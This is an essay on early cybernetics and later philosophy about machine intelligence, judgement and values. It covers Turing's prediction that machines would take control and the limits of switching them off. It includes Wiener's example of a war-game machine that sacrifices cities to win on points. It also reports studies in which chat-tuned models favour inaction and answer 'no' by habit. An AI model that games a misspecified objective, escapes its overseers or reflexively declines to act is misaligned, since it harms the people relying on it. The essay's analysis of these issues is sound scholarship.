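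Ashby wanted a machine that would work on a whole society. Its designers would name the conditions they wanted, which in his example were fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. They would then couple the machine to the economy so that it came to rest only when all three conditions held, and otherwise kept forcing changes, as the homeostat did when a magnet swung too far. Ashby proved that if the combined system ever settles into a permanent state, that state satisfies the conditions, but he did not prove that it will ever settle.

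As Ashby intended, people of ordinary intelligence could design this machine, because all its extra power goes into finding means. The designers still choose the ends, and the same machine would serve different conditions equally well. Ashby's scheme anticipates the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later claim that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. It also shows how much a short list of conditions leaves open. A government could satisfy all three by deporting the unemployed, the violent and the poor. A more selective machine would not prevent this, because it would only be better at finding arrangements that satisfy the list.

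### Searching all at once and searching in stages

Ashby had decided that brains do not work like one large homeostat, because trial and error becomes hopelessly slow as a problem grows. He devoted the second half of his 1956 article to this difficulty and proposed searching in stages.

Take a lock with four dials, each with ten digits. If the lock gives no sign until all four digits are right, a thief may have to try every combination:

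10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000.

At one a second this takes up to two hours and 47 minutes. If each dial clicks when it reaches its own digit, the thief can set them one after another, and needs at most

10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 trials.

A thief with an accomplice who truthfully answers yes-or-no questions could do better still. He would ask whether the combination is in the lower half of the 10,000 possibilities, then keep halving what remains in the same way. He would find it after at most 14 questions, because 2^14 is more than 10,000.

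Ashby considered a problem with a thousand components and a hundred possible values for each. Searching one component at a time takes 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one trial a second, while searching all the components at once takes 100^1000 trials, a number with two thousand zeros. Testing a million million combinations a second would remove only twelve of those zeros, so greater speed does little for a machine that searches badly. To outgrow its designer, a machine would need a better way of dividing up its problems, rather than just thinking like a person but faster.

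Ashby's own chess example shows how easily such calculations can go wrong. He assumed that each side had ten men with six possible moves each, calculated about 6^10 choices per turn, and concluded that a machine looking two moves ahead for both players would need nearly a billion billion years. But a chess player moves one man at a time and so has about 60 choices. Four turns give 60^4, or about 13 million, sequences, which a machine examining a million a second would finish in 13 seconds.

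Solving a problem in stages helps only if partial success can be detected, as when a lock's dial clicks. Ashby thought that economies often separate, at least temporarily, into parts that can be adjusted independently, but he presented this as likely and not yet properly explored. It is doubtful for his own examples, because he listed the difference between skilled and unskilled wages and the amount invested in heavy industry as components of a single answer, and the right wage difference depends on that investment.

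He also recommended searching in a model instead of in the world. For example, the astronomers Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams located Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. This method works only if a solution in the model corresponds to a solution in reality, a condition that later mattered in Wiener's example of a war game.

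### Turing's heretical theory

Turing made the bolder prediction in 1951, before either of Ashby's papers, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester, where a panel discussed each guest's presentation. Regular members included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

Turing hoped for machines whose intelligence would grow out of their own experience, as a child's does. He asked his listeners to assume such machines were possible and consider what would follow. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. Intellectuals might fear for their jobs but would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He said we should expect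 the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*.

His reasons suggest that machines would have a large advantage, but they don't quite establish it. A mathematician's skill mostly dies with her, while a machine could go on learning for centuries. But people also converse and leave books behind, so humanity as a whole already has some of both advantages. A long life also doesn't guarantee progress, because a machine that learned only from human teachers might stop improving once it had learned what they knew. It would need some other source of correction, such as the results of games in Ashby's argument.

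Turing's remark about trying to understand the machines does not settle whether their thought would differ in kind from human thought. He went on to speak of people keeping up "to the standard set by the machines", which suggests that machines would do the same kind of thinking better. But a machine might also be hard to follow because it reasons in different steps.

The weakest step in Turing's argument is the one from superior intelligence to control, because he gave the machines no motive for taking control. In another BBC talk that year, he considered keeping them subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". He thought that people would still feel greatly humbled, and that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines having a motive, and it also explains why being able to turn them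 off might not be enough.

### Wiener on the purpose put into the machine

Wiener lectured on the dangers of learning machines in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed the lecture the following May. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by rejecting the popular belief that machines cannot be original and must therefore always remain under human control. His argument has three premises:

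- Machines that learn find strategies that their makers did not foresee.
- They act faster than people can understand and criticise what they are doing.
- People usually describe their purposes incompletely, and a machine pursues the purpose as they described it.

Norbert Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine that nobody can effectively stop had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

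The evidence for unforeseen strategies came from a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that the program could learn to play a better game than he did after eight or ten hours of machine play. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but did not specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

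Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book with a preface from August 1963, described how such a program changes its play. It scores every legal move by adding up features with certain weights and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose that command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces have weights of 9, 4 and 4. One move gains two units of command and nothing else. Another gains one unit of command, one of mobility and two pieces. The scores are

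first move: 9 × 2 = 18
second move: 9 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 21,

and the machine takes the pieces. After studying the games it has won and lost, it might change the weights to 10, 3 and 2. The scores become

first move: 10 × 2 = 20
second move: 10 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 17,

and it now gives up the pieces for a stronger position. Its programmer wrote the procedure for changing the weights, but he did not choose the new weights or the move that follows from them.

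A game with fixed rules is a favourable case, and Samuel's program was a modest player. Wiener admitted that Samuel was no expert and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. In 1965 the world champion won all four games he played by mail against a later version. Still, the premise requires only that a machine sometimes surprise its maker, as Samuel's did.

Wiener also thought that machines could depart from their design by reproducing. His method was to feed random electrical noise into an unknown machine and a set of known circuits, then multiply each circuit's output by the machine's. The average product shows how much that circuit contributes to the machine's behaviour, and the apparatus can adjust its own settings accordingly. Together, the circuits then do what the original did, though they may look nothing like it. Copies would contain small errors, which later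 copies would inherit. If some versions lasted longer than others, a line of machines could evolve without anyone redesigning it. Wiener offered the scheme to show that this was possible, and did not use it in his argument about purposes.

Wiener's premise about speed requires only that a machine finish its task before anyone understands how it did so. The machine need not be more intelligent than people, and he expected the brain to remain better at some level of reasoning for a long time, even if that level kept rising. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped six months earlier. If the factory makes 50,000 bottles a day, he has about nine million of them to get rid of.

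The owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but he did not know that he should. Wiener compared such an owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he does not sense the position of his body. Turing's plan of cutting the power at strategic moments has the same weakness, because somebody has to recognise those moments.

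### The war game and the monkey's paw

Wiener illustrated how a purpose can go wrong by imagining a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Its makers would have to train it on a war game, as armies train their officers. Wiener warned that if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country really wants, the machine may well win on points while sacrificing everything its makers care about, including national survival.

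Suppose that the game awards ten points for destroying an enemy base and deducts three for losing a city. A plan that destroys 40 bases and loses 100 cities then earns

40 × 10 − 100 × 3 = 100 points,

while an armistice earns none. The machine chooses the war, and it has made no error in its own terms. Ashby's condition for searching in a model has failed, because the best plan in the game does not correspond to the best plan in the world. More skill would make matters worse, since a better player would find more such plans.

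Competent makers would deduct more for each city, but they would still need to score everything they care about. Wiener observed that a machine can learn a task in this way only if there is an objective test of success. War and business, unlike checkers, have no such test, so people have to formalise them as games before a machine can play, and are likely to leave out whatever is hard to score.

Wiener found the same danger in stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money from the factory where a machine has just killed his son. Wiener wrote that such magic grants a wish literally, regardless of what the person meant or would have been wiser to request. He also cited the jinni in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, but that story is about malice and does not fit the argument.

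The father's friends would have known without being told that he didn't want money on those terms. Wiener expected bad results wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose and communicate about it incompletely. Here the machine is foreign because it works at a different speed and lacks what people leave unsaid, neither of which requires strange concepts or a strange logic. A machine that had learned what people usually leave unsaid would be less foreign, but it might know what they wanted without having that as its purpose.

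### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In the reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. According to Samuel, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

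This reply counts against the part of Wiener's lecture that compares intelligent machines to slaves. Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his Roman master. But the slave had wishes of his own before his master bought him. If a machine has no wishes of its own, neither Wiener's comparison nor Butler's novel gives a reason to expect it to dominate its owner.

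Samuel's objection does much less damage to the main argument. His own program had found strategies he did not foresee, although his slogan seems to deny that machines can do this. Wiener later made this point. He granted that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's intelligence, but argued that Samuel would have had no trouble beating it if he had foreseen all its new habits. Samuel's point about the will also has no bearing on speed. And if a machine has only the intentions that people put into it, people have all the more reason to put in the right ones. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner because it has no will and does nothing but make bottles.

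Samuel conceded most of what Wiener's argument needed when he allowed that a machine could derive subsidiary intentions from its programmer's. In the war game, the programmer intends the machine to score points, and the machine, following the programmer's rules exactly, derives the subsidiary intention of sacrificing a hundred cities. Samuel was right that the programmer would be at fault, but the cities would still be lost.

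Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory will is also too narrow. A person's actions may have wholly mechanical causes and still come from what she wants, just as "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) had treated goal-seeking as compatible with determinism. A machine might then have a will too if it had the right sort of mechanism, though Samuel assumed that no machine could.

Two decades later, Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, calling Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and judging the fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's attitude of 1952, when Wiener had written that the dangers of machines came from no independent will and were merely "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener's view in 1960 was still close to this, since a badly chosen purpose is one of our own stupidities.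 He had added that machines which learn and act quickly can carry out such a purpose before we notice. Samuel said that by 1981 computers had done great good and no such disaster had happened. He also mentioned that they had become much faster, but this made Wiener's premise about speed more plausible.

Both men held people responsible for what their machines do, but Wiener doubted that people would accept this responsibility. He thought that many admired machines partly because they could shift responsibility for a dangerous decision onto a device that they could not fully understand but took to be objective. He compared this to a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks so that each man can believe he did not kill. He predicted that the official who presses the button in an atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way.

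## Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared Wiener's fear that people would use machines to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should keep some decisions for themselves however well computers perform, because computers calculate rather than judge as people do. Writers who think machine thought differs in kind from human thought still often point to this distinction.

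### The pharmacist's assistant

An invented case helps to separate judgement from things that resemble it. During a flood, a pharmacist's assistant with no criminal record opened her employer's locked cabinet, took insulin worth £2,000, and gave it to diabetic neighbours who had lost their own. She has pleaded guilty to theft. The sentencing guideline starts at twelve months in prison for an employee's theft of this value. It adds a third for theft during a public emergency and takes off a quarter for a guilty plea, which gives

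12 × 4/3 × 3/4 = 12 months.

The authors of the guideline wrote the rule about emergencies with looters in mind and never considered a case like hers.

Getting from these figures to twelve months is calculation. Following the rules takes slightly more, since someone has to recognise that a flood is a public emergency, but it leads to the same result. Prediction is a separate task, in which a program trained on thousands of old cases might estimate the chance that she will steal again at 3 per cent. The judge would want to know this, but it doesn't determine the sentence, because a man who has poisoned his only rival may be just as unlikely to offend again.

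Judgement means deciding what matters in a case and answering for the decision. The judge has to decide whether taking the insulin was anything like looting, and whether the rule's wording should count for more than its purpose. She then gives her reasons in open court, under her own name, and a higher court may overturn her decision. She might still impose the full twelve months, having concluded that no pharmacy can work if its staff open the cabinet whenever they think it right. The calculation also gives twelve months, but she would have considered whether the rule ought to apply.

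A programmer could add an exception for people who take medicine to save lives, but the next defendant may have taken a boat to rescue someone. Immanuel Kant described the general difficulty in 1781. If people needed a rule to tell them how to apply a rule, they would need another to apply that one, and so on without end. At some point a person has to see, without a further rule, that a case falls under a rule. This counts against a computer that can only follow rules its programmers have written out, but much less against a system that learns from examples, which doesn't consult a written rule for each new case either.

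### Weizenbaum's argument from history

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements back into questions. It did not understand what people typed, but they confided in it, and some psychiatrists thought such programs might treat patients. This alarmed Weizenbaum, but according to the University of St Andrews lecture notes *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he attacked certain uses of AI and did not argue that AI was impossible.

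Weizenbaum held that an intelligence is shaped by the problems its owner faces. A human being starts as a helpless infant, depends on other people's care, falls ill, and knows that death will come. People learn much from this that they cannot put into words. A computer has faced none of these problems, so its intelligence, however great, is shaped by different ones. He therefore concluded that computers and men "are not species of the same genus", and that a computer's intelligence must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*).

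Weizenbaum also distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes deciding as a computational activity that people can eventually program, and choosing as a product of judgement, which can include emotions and other non-mathematical factors. A program could decide on twelve months for the pharmacist's assistant, but on his view it could not choose to apply the guideline to her.

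The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum quoted this with dismay. In a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy stood by the remark, provided that it meant what we could eventually tell a computer. They disagreed about whether judges know anything that can be learned only by living a human life.

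Weizenbaum acknowledged that his argument also applies to people. He thought that every culture has matters on which no outsider can decide responsibly. An outsider could reach a decision, if only by tossing a coin, but any basis he had for it would be inappropriate. A judge who has never been poor or seriously ill has not shared part of many defendants' histories, but courts let her sentence them. If she can make up for this by listening and reading, then the need for a shared history is a matter of degree, and someone has to say how much is enough.

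Language models make the question harder because, unlike the computers of 1976, they have learned from an enormous amount of writing about illness, fear and guilt. Weizenbaum could reply that the important knowledge is what people never manage to write down. He may be right, but this is difficult to test because neither side can state that knowledge.

### Whether a computer cannot judge or ought not to

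Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions but argued, in a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, that they "ought not be given such tasks". Even if some of their decisions turned out to be correct, he thought, computers would have reached them on a basis that no human being should accept. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, described the book as being about the immorality of applying computers to tasks that only humans ought to do.

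A computer's performance is evidence about whether it can judge, but good performance alone cannot refute the claim that it ought not to judge, because that claim is about the people who would hand the decision over. A neighbour might choose a better school for a child than the parents would, but it does not follow that the neighbour should choose.

In his 1977 article *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, the American legal scholar Anthony D'Amato separated the two claims with a thought experiment. He supposed that someone had found an algorithm for all the rules, principles and policies in statutes, constitutions and precedents, so that a computer could decide even the hardest cases by existing law. The computer, he assumed, would have no discretion and would not imitate it by deciding at random. He then asked what people would gain or lose if computers made every legal decision.

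This supposition favours the computer, because it assumes that existing law already contains an answer for the pharmacist's assistant. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that existing law normally contains a right answer even in hard cases. H. L. A. Hart thought that legal rules sometimes fail to settle a case, and that the judge must then make new law. If Hart was right, no algorithm can find the answer to such cases in existing law, and someone with the authority to choose must supply one.

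One of Weizenbaum's reasons for withholding such decisions was practical. The University of St Andrews lecture notes *What computers shouldn't do* list law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the tasks he would keep from computers, especially because nobody can understand large AI programs. In their example, a person may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move. The assistant could hardly appeal against a sentence if nobody could tell her the reason for it. This is a strong objection to an opaque program, but it would no longer apply if engineers built one whose stated reasons were reliably the reasons that produced its decisions.

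Weizenbaum also objected to what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, the habit of treating every question as one about means. In his example from the Vietnam War, some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not think it enough to object on moral grounds, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. These scientists had human childhoods, yet they calculated where they ought to have judged. So a human history does not guarantee judgement, though Weizenbaum could still be right that judgement requires one.

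### Reckoning and caring

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing at the University of Toronto, drew a similar line in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk, he calls the calculative rationality at which computers excel "reckoning". He applied the term to both older programs that follow written rules and newer ones that learn from data. The University of Toronto summarises his view of judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, which Smith thought AI was nowhere near achieving.

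Smith started from the premise that a thinker has to sort the world into things and properties before reasoning about it, and that every way of sorting leaves something out. A sentencing program might record the assistant's case as a theft, a value of £2,000, an employee and an emergency. It can process these entries without a mistake and still fail to represent what happened, because they omit why the assistant took the insulin. The judge can notice that the entries don't fit. To do this, she has to distinguish her description of the case from the case itself and change the description when the two conflict. Smith argued that this takes a commitment to the world beyond one's representations, which means caring whether those representations are true.

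The premise about caring comes from the American philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about language, and argued that only a being that cares about who it is can care about guilt or folly, or really understand a story about them. By this standard, a computer could not even understand the assistant's file.

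Philosophy Now's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains the remark by saying that computers have no "skin in the game", so the outcome means nothing to them. This explanation fits the courtroom badly, because a judge who stands to gain or lose by a verdict has to withdraw from the case. The caring that judgement requires must be about getting the decision right, which fits Smith's own word "dispassionate".

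Some machines correct their descriptions against the world. A robot that bumps into a wall where its map shows a door can redraw the map, and a language model, if asked, may well answer that the emergency rule was meant for looters. Smith could reply that nothing matters to either system, and that each only follows a procedure for correcting errors. The dispute is then whether caring is more than a reliable tendency to notice and correct one's mistakes and, if so, whether only living things can care.

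An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) concludes from Haugeland's remark that people should not trust software with life-and-death decisions. But people trust smoke alarms with their lives, even though smoke alarms don't care about anything. A surgeon who doesn't care is dangerous because she may stop paying attention, and machines don't usually fail that way. Haugeland's remark is a better reason for distrust in cases like the assistant's, where someone has to notice that the usual criteria do not fit.

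An essay on the website Edge gives a psychological version of the same argument. Its example is a hiker who meets a mountain lion, feels fear and surprise, and thinks "I need to stay calm". Citing recent work in psychology and philosophy, the essay suggests that a single process, both cognitive and affective, underlies the thoughts and the feelings. It argues that machines process information without the affective part, so their thinking differs in kind from ours. If this is right, the judge's discomfort at sending the assistant to prison may be part of how she notices that the guideline doesn't fit. But this is a claim about how people reach their judgements, and a machine might notice the same misfit in another way.

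### GPT-4o and the newspaper ethicist

Experiments on moral advice test the first half of judgement, deciding what matters. In 2025 the psychologist Danica Dillion and three colleagues published two that compared language models with people. In the first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters found a GPT model's moral explanations slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary participants. In the second, 900 people rated the advice that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", Appiah's *New York Times* column. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

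These ratings measure how the advice struck its readers. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said it was wrong-headed to assume that the average opinion of casual online raters is more reliable than Appiah's. A reader in a hurry might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff took the opposite view in the same article, arguing that models reason about morals far better than the average person because they have read about many more situations than anyone could live through.

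In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out another weakness. GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns in Dillion's sample, along with Appiah's answers. The researchers avoided this by using 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that a difference in style would not decide the result. Their raters included 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 of the 18 academics and clergy on an expert panel.

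Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time, without knowing whether it came from GPT-4 or Appiah, found the two about equally useful. Raters who saw both side by side preferred GPT-4's advice in 57 per cent of their choices. Online raters preferred it most often, at 59.6 per cent, while the business students were almost evenly split. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made these comparisons, too few to rule out a clear preference for either side. On this evidence, GPT-4's advice was about as useful to readers as Appiah's.

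Style may explain part of these results. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's apparent superiority to its writing style. Copying Appiah's style reduces this problem but introduces another, because somebody who can imitate a good judge's opinions may not be able to judge. Terwiesch told Scientific American that GPT-4 "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah".

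### The same dilemma asked two ways

A better test is to change something that ought not to matter and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a judge asks a language model whether she should send the pharmacist's assistant to prison, and it answers no. She then says that the guideline sentence will take effect automatically, and asks whether she should stop it. If the model answers no again, its two answers lead to opposite results for the assistant. Omission bias, which people also have, is the preference for letting things happen over making them happen when the outcomes are equally good or bad.

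*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and the models answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The models also showed this bias in the second study, which reworded the dilemmas for 474 new participants, and in the third, which used everyday conflicts from an internet forum with 491 participants.

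404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required them to do nothing. They also tended to answer no whatever the question. When the researchers reversed a question about the forum conflicts, people's answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

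The biases in these results probably came from the way developers turned the model into an assistant, so they are not good evidence that machines only calculate. In the fourth study, Cheung and her co-authors compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version with pretraining alone had neither, and nor did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. A machine that learns from text therefore need not have these biases.

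Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, extended the test to more dilemmas and some newer models. They wrote 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is ready to end its suffering. One version asks whether the driver will tell the friend to go ahead, and the other asks whether the driver will stop him. A model that answers no to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Tossing a coin for each version would give two noes a quarter of the time, two yeses a quarter of the time, and consistent answers (one yes and one no) half the time.

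| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

The two smallest models that Lee and colleagues tested were less consistent than a coin toss. In each of the three model families they compared, the larger model answered no to both versions of a dilemma less often than the smaller one. The more recent models still gave inconsistent answers to between 18 and 28 per cent of the dilemmas.

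Lee and colleagues only partly replicated the 2025 study. They had no human participants, so they cannot say whether the newer models are still more biased than people. They also chose dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when it played five kinds of moral philosopher, and these produced more bias than dilemmas drawn at random. In their design, "no" always means doing nothing, so the test cannot separate a preference for inaction from a habit of answering "no". Cheung and her co-authors had found that habit to be a separate bias.

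The eight models in the main experiment were consistent 64 per cent of the time when they had to reply at once, and 72 per cent when they reasoned step by step. Reasoning reduced how often they answered no to both versions from 30 to 14 per cent, but increased how often they answered yes to both from 6 to 14 per cent. When the models gave a provisional answer and then argued against it, they answered no to both 40 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models were rationalising their first answer, which human judges also do.

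Models' moral answers have also proved unstable in other ways. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models do not hold up. Answers can also vary when the question stays the same. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports an experiment in which two OpenAI models were each asked a thousand times whether the user should divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, and in most of the remaining cases it avoided the question. The reasoning model o1-mini answered yes 99.2 per cent of the time.

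### Whether good verdicts show judgement

One answer is that good verdicts are the best available evidence of judgement. Nobody can inspect a human judge's commitment to the world. Courts promote judges because their decisions are upheld on appeal and their reasons make sense, and refusing the same evidence from a machine would be a double standard. The evidence is strongest in cases unlike any the judge has met before, because memory alone will not produce good answers to them. Omission bias doesn't disqualify a machine either, since most people share it and are still credited with judgement.

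The opposite answer is that a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. A model might recommend mercy for the pharmacist's assistant because the question invited the answer no, or because Appiah would have recommended it. Consistency doesn't prove judgement either, since a program that sent every thief to prison would be perfectly consistent without considering anything about them. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

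The first answer seems right about deciding what matters, provided that the evidence includes more than single verdicts. A researcher could vary the details of the assistant's case. The recommendation should stay the same if the question is reworded or the assistant has a different name, but it should change if she sold the insulin at three times the price or if her neighbours could have walked to a hospital. If a system passed such tests across many unfamiliar cases, calling its work mere reckoning would do little to help predict how it would treat the next defendant. The models in these experiments were too sensitive to wording to pass, although the larger ones did better.

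Smith could still object that such a system is not committed to the truth of its descriptions. No set of verdicts could settle whether it is, because an uncommitted system might get the same cases right. But if it might, the objection is no longer a reason to expect worse decisions, which was much of why it mattered in practice.

Verdicts are even weaker evidence about the second half of judgement, which is answering for the decision. A judge answers for a sentence because other people can demand her reasons, overturn her decision and remove her from office, and because she minds if they do. A program's output can be overturned, but the program has no office or reputation to lose. A human judge could take a model's advice and answer for the sentence herself. This would meet much of Weizenbaum's objection if she really weighed the advice. If she signed whatever the model recommended, she would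 be legally responsible for the sentence without anyone having judged the case. Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6 per cent of people wanted a human adviser before they had seen any advice, but that only 53.2 per cent of a second group preferred the human's advice to the model's after reading both and knowing which was which. Maier told Dolan that his team had not tested how far biased advice sways its recipients.

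## Whether values require life and need

Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn, and one possible reason is biological. Food matters to an animal because the animal will die without it, while a computer faces no comparable threat. If values can come only from needs of this kind, present machines have no values of their own, and people need not fear that machines will pursue strange ones.

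### Serving an end and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas made an early version of this argument in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). He attacked the claim by Wiener and his colleagues that a homing torpedo has a purpose in the same sense as a hunting cat. Jonas distinguished serving an end from having one. The torpedo serves the navy that fires it, but it has no interest of its own in hitting the ship, and it is destroyed if it does.

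The feedback account connects perception directly to movement. Jonas thought that in animals, concern about the outcome comes between the two. A hungry cat stalks a mouse that it might ignore after a meal. He traced this concern to metabolism. A living body constantly breaks down and replaces its own material, so it has to keep finding more or die. A machine exists whether or not it is running. Jonas concluded that only a being that must act to go on existing has anything at stake or any ends of its own.

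By this standard, the homeostat has only something like a need, since it can safely be switched off. But a tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can also dry out, suspend its metabolism for years and revive when it gets wet. It still has to eat once it revives, so the example weakens Jonas's contrast but doesn't remove it.

A robot that has to find a socket before its battery runs down is a harder case. If it fails, someone can recharge it the next day and it will be as good as before, whereas nobody can revive a starved cat with a meal. But suppose the robot's program and everything it has learned are stored in memory that goes blank when the power fails, like the working memory of most computers. The robot must then act to go on existing, at least as the robot it has become. It is hard to believe that a different memory chip gives it a stake in the world. If it doesn't, meeting Jonas's condition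 is not enough to give a being ends of its own.

### Systems that make themselves

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela (1980) called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes that produces its own components, and those components keep the network running and set it apart from its surroundings as a unit. A living cell is autopoietic. Its enzymes help make more enzymes and the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so that they can keep working. A car contains many processes too, but none of them makes its pistons or doors. Maturana and Varela called such machines allopoietic because they produce something other than themselves. The robot with the forgetful memory is also allopoietic.

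In their terms, an autopoietic system is a homeostatic machine that keeps its own organisation constant, which makes a cell sound like an elaborate homeostat. In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos reject this "Ashbyan interpretation" and argue that autopoiesis requires both self-production and intrinsic instability. A cell falls apart if it stops producing its parts, whereas a homeostat remains a homeostat even when it stops adjusting itself.

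Maturana and Varela regarded living things as machines and did not derive values from autopoiesis. They thought that purpose, in a cell as much as in a car, belongs to an observer's description and plays no part in how the machine is organised. They also thought that systems made of many different materials could have the same organisation, and that any physical system with it would be alive. So their theory does not rule out a living machine built by people.

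Varela later changed his mind about purpose. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argued that meaning and value are real biological features, which arise when a living thing establishes its own identity. Most writers since Immanuel Kant had held that organisms only look purposeful to an observer. A bacterium, for example, exists only as long as its processes renew it. Sugar in the water helps these processes continue, and poison stops them. By Weber and Varela's reasoning, sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching.

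The doubtful step is from "helps it to continue" to "is good for it". A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts more wax and draws in fresh air. A draught can put the flame out, but few people would say that the draught had harmed it. A defender of Weber and Varela could reply that a bacterium changes direction when food becomes scarce, and a flame does not. But this is correction by feedback, which Jonas thought insufficient. The defender has to combine the two conditions and say that a being has needs if it constantly renews itself and also adjusts its behaviour to keep doing so. Living things are the only clear examples so far. This gives "need" a definite meaning, but the defender would still have to show that all values depend on needs.

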